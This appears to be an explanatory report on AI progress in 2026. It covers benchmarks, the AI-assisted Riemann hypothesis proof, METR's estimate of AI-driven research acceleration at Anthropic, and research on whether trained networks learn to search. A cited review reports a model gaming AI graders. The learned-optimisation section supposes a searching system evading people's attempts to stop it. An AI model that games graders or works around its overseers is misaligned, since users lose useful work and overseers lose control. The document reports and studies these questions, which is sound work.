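AI models have also saturated mathematical benchmarks. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch made the corrections because 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole contained errors, and a flawed answer key can make a strong model look weaker than it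 is.

Computer security offers a test of longer sequences of actions. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32, in 3 out of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step. At 98% per step, a model would complete more than half of its attempts. The simulation had no defenders to detect the intruder and lock it out, so it tested attacks on a weakly protected network rather than one with a good security team.

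High scores on hard problems also don't guarantee that a model is good at everyday work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the version OpenAI released in November 2026, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. The reviewer also warns that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, whether or not it suits the user. Most of the feedback in the reviewer's informal sample was negative, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

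### Two results on the Riemann hypothesis

Press reports in the second half of 2026 seemed to disagree about whether AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis because there were two results, and only the one announced in November was a proof.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, its value is:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

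Mathematicians can extend the function to other values of s, and the places where it equals zero hold detailed information about the prime numbers. Some of these zeros, at the negative even integers, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2, which places them on a vertical line called the critical line. If so, the frequency of primes always stays close to its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by no more than about 1.1 million. It implies a similar limit on the error for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes directly.

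#### The August bound

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic stated that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Scientific American was right to report at the time that the problem was no closer to a solution. Even a bound of 100% would not have been a proof, because the proportion is a limit as one counts zeros further up the line. There could still be infinitely many exceptions if their share shrank towards zero, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

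The result involved little human guidance. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

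According to Anthropic's account of the session, a coordinating copy gave each of the others a written brief and asked for a control case. The control was a function similar to Riemann's for which the corresponding hypothesis is false. Any argument that would also "prove" the false version must contain a mistake, so the copies could reject many bad ideas long before writing a full proof.

Claude's paper *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* relies heavily on existing methods. Two groups of mathematicians had recently shown how to use a technique from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof based on older papers and asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude.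 Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine also confirmed the bound by a more intuitive route and took the work further, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. These confirmations make the result very secure. The reliance on earlier work also suggests that part of Claude's advantage was that it could try far more combinations of existing ideas than a person has time for.

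#### The November proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

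A Lean proof can be free of errors and still prove something other than what its author claims. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who was already 98 or 99% certain that the result was correct, raised this concern in a news story quoted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers isolated the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted before Alpöge's announcement, and used two independent tools to confirm that his code proves exactly that statement.

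They also had to guard against faults in the checking software. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to decide whether each step is valid. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. All the checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Several other people repeated the checks. The hypothesis is therefore proved, as far as computers can establish, and articles that mention only the 67.2% bound describe the earlier result.

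Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, produced the shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, within five days, and it passed the same kinds of checks. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for mathematicians with the help of several AI systems. As of late November, the guide still depended on 13 statements that it did not itself fully prove. According to MeteoWeb, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the central argument on 2 December. Two days later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but predicted that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its president said it had not decided whether to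 award the prize.

Some mathematicians think this matters more than the speed of the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. These are reasonable objections to the result as a contribution to human knowledge, but they are weaker as objections to Claude's ability, since a correct proof is no easier to find just because people struggle to follow it. They also show how much depended on Lean, because without it nobody could have relied on 17 million lines that no one had read.

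It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and Claude made technical advances in areas he had not mastered. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician Persiflage says that Alpöge's success must owe something both to his skill with AI and to his access to better models and more computing power, but that it is unclear how much to each. One test would be to give the same model to a mathematician who doesn't know the proof and has no special experience with AI, and see how far they get on a problem of similar difficulty.

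The proof's wider significance depends on how many problems have an automatic checker like Lean. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He also thought the result answered the suspicion that AI had been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. One success can't show how often AI would solve equally hard problems, but this was close to the hardest one anyone would have listed.

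### The distance to superintelligence

DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually everything people do. Claude and Alpöge arguably passed a test of that kind on the Riemann hypothesis, where generations of mathematicians had tried and failed. The table compares the wider record with this threshold. All the proposed results would need outside confirmation, and the system would have to achieve them without expert guidance.

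| Requirement | Record by early December 2026 | Result that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Superhuman at board games and some mathematics, but worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | One system beats leading expert teams in nearly all of a long list of fields that its developers did not choose |
| Reliability | METR's headline figures allow failure half the time, and KataGo still loses to unusual play | The system keeps its lead over expert teams at 99% success, and skilled attackers find no repeatable way to defeat it |
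| Length of work | About a working week at 50% success in METR's tests | The system completes projects that would occupy a large research organisation for a decade |
| Tasks without a checker | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful | Experts who don't know the source prefer its research plans and policies to those of the best teams, and later events prove them right |
| Action in the physical world | The leading results all took place on computers | The system directs the building of factories or the development of medicines better than the best companies do |

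The gap in task length is the easiest to quantify, though the figures can mislead. An expert works about 500 weeks in ten years. If a one-week horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 500 weeks in about 32 months. Twenty thousand experts work about ten million weeks in ten years, and reaching a horizon that long would take 23 doublings, or seven years. Both calculations use the task length at which a system fails half the time, and both assume that a trend in mostly checkable tasks will continue far beyond any length that METR has tested.

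The longer figure may also overstate what a system needs, because many copies of an AI could divide the problem, as the experts would, and each copy could then manage with a much shorter horizon. The Riemann proof took about six weeks, although METR expected the best public models to finish week-long tasks only half the time. These results are consistent because METR measures how often a model succeeds across a range of tasks, while Alpöge had a more advanced internal model and chose the direction himself. He could also use Lean to throw out mistakes, and a good checker lets people assemble a long piece of work from many unreliable attempts.

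That remedy can't be used where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until much later. A plan for a new city, for example, might impress expert reviewers and still fail when people move in. Comparing AI with human teams on such work would take years, and each plan would get only one trial, so luck could easily decide the result. A fair comparison would need dozens of similar projects.

We have the least evidence about physical work. Being able to prove theorems doesn't help a robot fit a pipe behind a wall, but a system without a body could still direct people who can do such work. How much the lack of a body would limit the system depends on whether planning or manual work holds a project back. In drug development, where trials take years, an AI system could meet the threshold only if better choices, such as picking drugs that rarely fail, saved more time than it lost waiting for trials.

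## Whether AI systems can now build stronger AI systems

If people can't build a superhuman general system directly, they may be able to build AI that does it for them. This is recursive self-improvement, the route to superintelligence that Good described in the 1960s. For a long time nobody had data on it. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI, and in November METR published its study of Anthropic.

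METR attributed a doubling in the speed of progress mostly to AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much is gained from extra research effort and how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder, so the doubling alone doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

### The growth model

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. A simple version of the model that economists use for research is:

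growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and must wait for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 0.5, software that has become four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

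Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the extra effort from a doubling of S multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the harder discoveries divide it by 2^0.4, or 1.32. The rate is then about 1.15 times as high, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the two exponents swap values, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

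| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 0 | 1 | 5 years | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 10.1 years | No limit |

In the top row, endless doublings fit into a finite time because their lengths shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + … ≈ 7.7 times the first doubling

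No real company could reach the end of that row. The fifty-first doubling would take about four hours, and by then the software would be about a million billion times as efficient as at the start. Large training runs take weeks or months, so four hours would be too short to test a new method at full scale. Any task also needs some minimum amount of computation. Long before that point, λ would fall because faster researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments, or β would rise because few improvements were left to find. But if the feedback stopped after ten doublings, the company would still have software about a thousand times as efficient on the same chips.

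If λ − β is negative, AI research still progresses, but it slows down unless the company adds chips or people. AI companies have been adding both for years.

Nobody outside the companies has good estimates of either exponent for current AI research. Cotra weights researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equally, which makes λ 0.5 for labour alone. The feedback would then sustain itself only if β were below 0.5. But better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips could run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, λ would be 1 under her assumption, and the feedback could continue despite a much steeper rise in difficulty.

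We can't tell from a doubling in research speed whether progress will keep accelerating. Two companies could both have a λ of 0.5, but a β of 0.3 at the first and 0.7 at the second. If AI suddenly quadruples research effort at both, the rate of progress doubles at both, so they look identical at first. If AI then takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, three doublings later the first company's doubling time will have fallen by a third, while the second's will have risen by half.

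### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has done the most detailed outside study of this question so far. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had free use of the company's models, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys.

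METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this estimate, the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR also gave an overall judgement, which draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

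#### What the index measures

The figure of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Because models soon exhaust any single benchmark, Epoch's index combines many of them by estimating an ability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the parameter *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

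"Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on this scale, but ten points at the top may make more or less practical difference than ten points at the bottom.

Like most benchmarks, the index favours checkable tasks. If progress had doubled in speed on checkable tasks and stayed the same on everything else, an index made up entirely of checkable tasks would show a doubling, but the average over equal amounts of both kinds of work would be only 1.5 times the old rate. METR lists this bias among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including evidence that models' real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than their scores.

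#### How much the choice of models matters

The estimate of 1.9 is sensitive to the choice of method and models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

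The estimated acceleration also depends on the date chosen for its start. When Anthropic fitted its own trend earlier in 2026, growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the acceleration was dated from Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it was dated from the next model, Opus 4.6. So few models came after the later date that one unusually good model could produce most of the difference.

METR had data from models that Anthropic has not released. The technical card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 times when METR added the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.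 thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models are the best evidence against that reading, but outsiders cannot test them.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it was less confident in ruling out other causes. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

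METR thought that when the acceleration began in late 2025, causes other than AI probably played a large part. New methods can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well straight and curved trends predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models were already common during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain the whole change after October 2025. A later advance of the same kind might explain some of it.

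In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought and partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

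A twelvefold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding 12 times as fast, they take about 0.4 weeks instead of five. The experiments still take five weeks, so the whole project takes about 5.4 weeks, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

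People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own open-source projects when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. The tools are far better now, so the trial is poor evidence of their present effect, but it is still a good reason to distrust a figure of 12 that comes from a poll.

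METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a no. Based on other evidence, METR agreed that the risk from these models was very low. But it also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR thought was happening by November.

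### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November report, as it had the right to do, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that this was far from ideal for such an important question. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

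According to thezvi, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. That part bears most directly on the growth model. METR saw no sign that a lack of new algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. If METR is right, λ isn't about to fall sharply and β isn't very large. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

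Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since METR fears the effects of faster progress. But a second independent team could examine the evidence in confidence, as METR did, and, without publishing any of the methods, tell the public whether it reached the same conclusions.

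Anthropic has given different accounts of its progress in public and in private. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

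The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra describes two conditions for what the policy calls dramatic acceleration. Progress must be going, or be about to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

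Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. The policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, while METR compared recent progress with the average over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that period, recent progress could be twice the average without being twice the fastest rate. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

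### Research without a human in charge

In the growth model, research effort rises in step with software quality because AI does all the research. That is not yet true at Anthropic, whose employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

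The companies' automation figures are consistent with this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed of research would therefore require AI to speed up the work that people still lead.

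Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This share counts every line equally, so a thousand lines that tidy up a data pipeline count for more than ten lines that change how a model learns, even if the ten lines produce most of the next model's improvement.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to intervene, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

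Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents could do with less help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They used shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on a question from a paper that people have written but not yet published. The paper can't have been in the agent's training data, and its authors can judge the agent's answer. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers on their results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

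Two rejections can't establish a failure rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The models were also older than the ones METR studied at Anthropic. But the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. An agent that can do all the engineering is very useful to a researcher who knows which experiment is worth running, but much less useful to a company that wants to run without researchers.

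### Which doubts survive

Before METR's report, many people who followed AI closely expected it to speed up AI progress only slightly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's own team had thought a substantial speedup unlikely because each advance is harder than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. Those expectations now look too low for Anthropic, although 1.3 times is still at the edge of what METR considers possible.

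Greenblatt's range may not be too low for the industry. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is much closer to it, and Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. Anthropic might be ahead of its rivals in using AI for research, or it might have been slower than they were in the baseline period.

The doubt about autonomy remains almost as strong. METR did not find AI running the most important research by itself, and the rejected papers also support this doubt. It matters more for an explosion than for the present speed-up, because if people have to choose the experiments, they will limit the pace more and more as everything else gets faster. If choosing the right experiment takes one week of the ten-week project and AI can't help with it, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

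Ramez Naam has estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. METR's finding makes strong feedback more plausible, because AI's contribution is larger than most people had thought. But it doesn't refute Naam, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much AI's contribution grows as AI improves, not on its current size. A company could get a doubling from AI assistance and then find that better assistants bring only small further gains.

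Lorica thinks the central finding is significant despite its limits, and that seems right. The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, AI probably caused most of it, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further speed-up. No one yet knows whether it will sustain itself.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most direct evidence would be a series of doubling times, adjusted for growth in chips and staff. If λ − β is 0.2, the rate of progress rises by 15% with each doubling of software quality. METR estimates the rate at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so software would have to double nearly three times before the rate reached the top of that interval. Genewein and colleagues give a long-run rate of threefold a year, at which algorithms double in efficiency every seven or eight months. Cotra thinks algorithms may now be improving two to three times as fast at Anthropic, and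 at that pace three doublings would take eight to eleven months. A company with good records could therefore have a fair idea by late 2027 of whether its doubling times were getting shorter.

Those records would need a better measure than benchmark scores. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One alternative is to record how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. A method that needs half as much computing power to reach that standard is twice as efficient. The standard should include work that can't be checked automatically, such as research proposals that experts rank without knowing who wrote them.

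Companies could measure AI's contribution with experiments instead of polls. They could randomly assign projects to researchers using either the newest internal model or one from six months earlier, and compare how much each project improved training. If they also varied the number of chips per project, they could estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is the main uncertainty about λ. The drawback is that projects with older models or fewer chips would probably go more slowly. The experiment would also have to run inside a company, since nobody else has the models.

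Outsiders could do more shadow evaluations. With 50 unpublished questions instead of two, they could measure a success rate of about 50% to within 14 percentage points. Reviewers could judge the agents' papers mixed with human ones, without knowing which is which, which would remove any bias towards the answer that the original authors had already chosen. The most useful questions would require the agent to decide what to investigate, because people at Anthropic still lead that part of research.

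A company could also test the whole loop on a small scale. It would give an AI system a fixed budget of chips and ask it to train the best small model it could, with no human decisions. A team of people with ordinary tools would get the same task and budget. The resulting model would probably be too small to do research itself, but the company could use the AI system's training methods on its next large model, then repeat the contest with that model in the AI system's place. If the AI system beat the people, and its lead grew over several rounds on the same budget, λ would probably be greater than β for that kind of research. If its lead shrank, the company would need more chips or people to keep up the pace.

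## Whether trained networks carry out searches of their own

Benchmark scores and research speed measure what AI systems achieve, but not how a trained network arrives at its actions. The network may have learned during training to recognise kinds of situation and do what worked in similar ones. Or it may search, which means generating possible actions, predicting their results and picking the one it rates best.

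Suppose two delivery robots cross a city every day, one following a memorised route and the other searching a map. On ordinary days they may drive the same streets, so an observer could not tell them apart. When a bridge closes, the first robot is stuck, while the second finds another route, perhaps one that nobody has driven before. The difference matters in arguments about dangerous AI because if people try to stop a system that searches, it might likewise find a way around the obstacle that its makers had not considered.

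### The definition of a learned optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. If training produces a network that does this, the network is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser". The objective it learns may differ from the one it was rewarded for. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for red things instead.

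On this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. By Alex Flint's definition, a system is an optimiser if it tends towards its target states, whether or not it carries out a search.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a searcher. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation in total, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different response. Producing a network that can do x bits of its own searching uses up f(x) of the total. The rest goes into stored responses, which have to cover all N situations, so each situation gets:

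(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building in 10 bits of search uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, a network that only stores responses provides 100 bits per situation, while one that also searches provides 50 + 10, or 60. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10.5. The two networks are equal at 50 situations, and above that the one that searches provides more.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so a stored response often works in several of them. Gradient descent also works by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless, so training might never produce a network that searches, even if one would perform better.

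Hubinger and colleagues' definition sharply separates optimizers from other systems, though the difference may be one of degree. A network might compare two moves or two million, look one step ahead or fifty, and rely on learned heuristics to decide which options to consider. It might also repeatedly improve a single plan without ever comparing complete alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

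*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search, which makes the question easier to test. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

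### Strong chess without a built-in search

In 2019 the best chess programs, such as AlphaZero, relied on search that their developers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained such a network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer predicts the value of every legal move and chooses the move with the highest value, with no added search software to look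 further ahead.

| Player | Built-in search during play | Rating in a tournament among these programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations a move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
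| Stockfish 16, as used for the estimates | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorised positions cannot explain its results. Good performance in new situations is therefore not enough to show that a system uses a built-in search.

Explicit search still brought a large advantage. The version of Stockfish that the transformer had learned from was rated 412 points higher, which implies that it would score about 91% against the transformer. When several moves seemed certain to win, the transformer sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game, because it evaluated each position afresh and carried no plan over from one move to the next.

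Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the network played and did not intervene on its internal workings, so they could not tell whether it had learned a search of its own. Their tests of networks with different numbers of layers provide some evidence that it had, though inconclusive. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of a set of puzzles, and those with eight or more solved about 80%. Extra layers give a network more successive steps of calculation, which a hidden search would need, but they could also improve its pattern recognition.

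### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internal workings of the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's built-in search. This network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not. The winning line in each puzzle had at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

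For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If Leela was looking ahead, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land should affect its choice of first move.

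Replacing that square's numbers in the tenth layer did lower the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move would land, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues then interfered with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between positions. In one attention unit, a single connection carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the unit's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15%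 for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves. It doesn't establish that Leela searches in the sense of comparing alternatives, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, in difficult positions that Leela solved. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles chosen to study alternative lines. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it was evaluating both. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, but the probe's accuracy there was low, and seven moves seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

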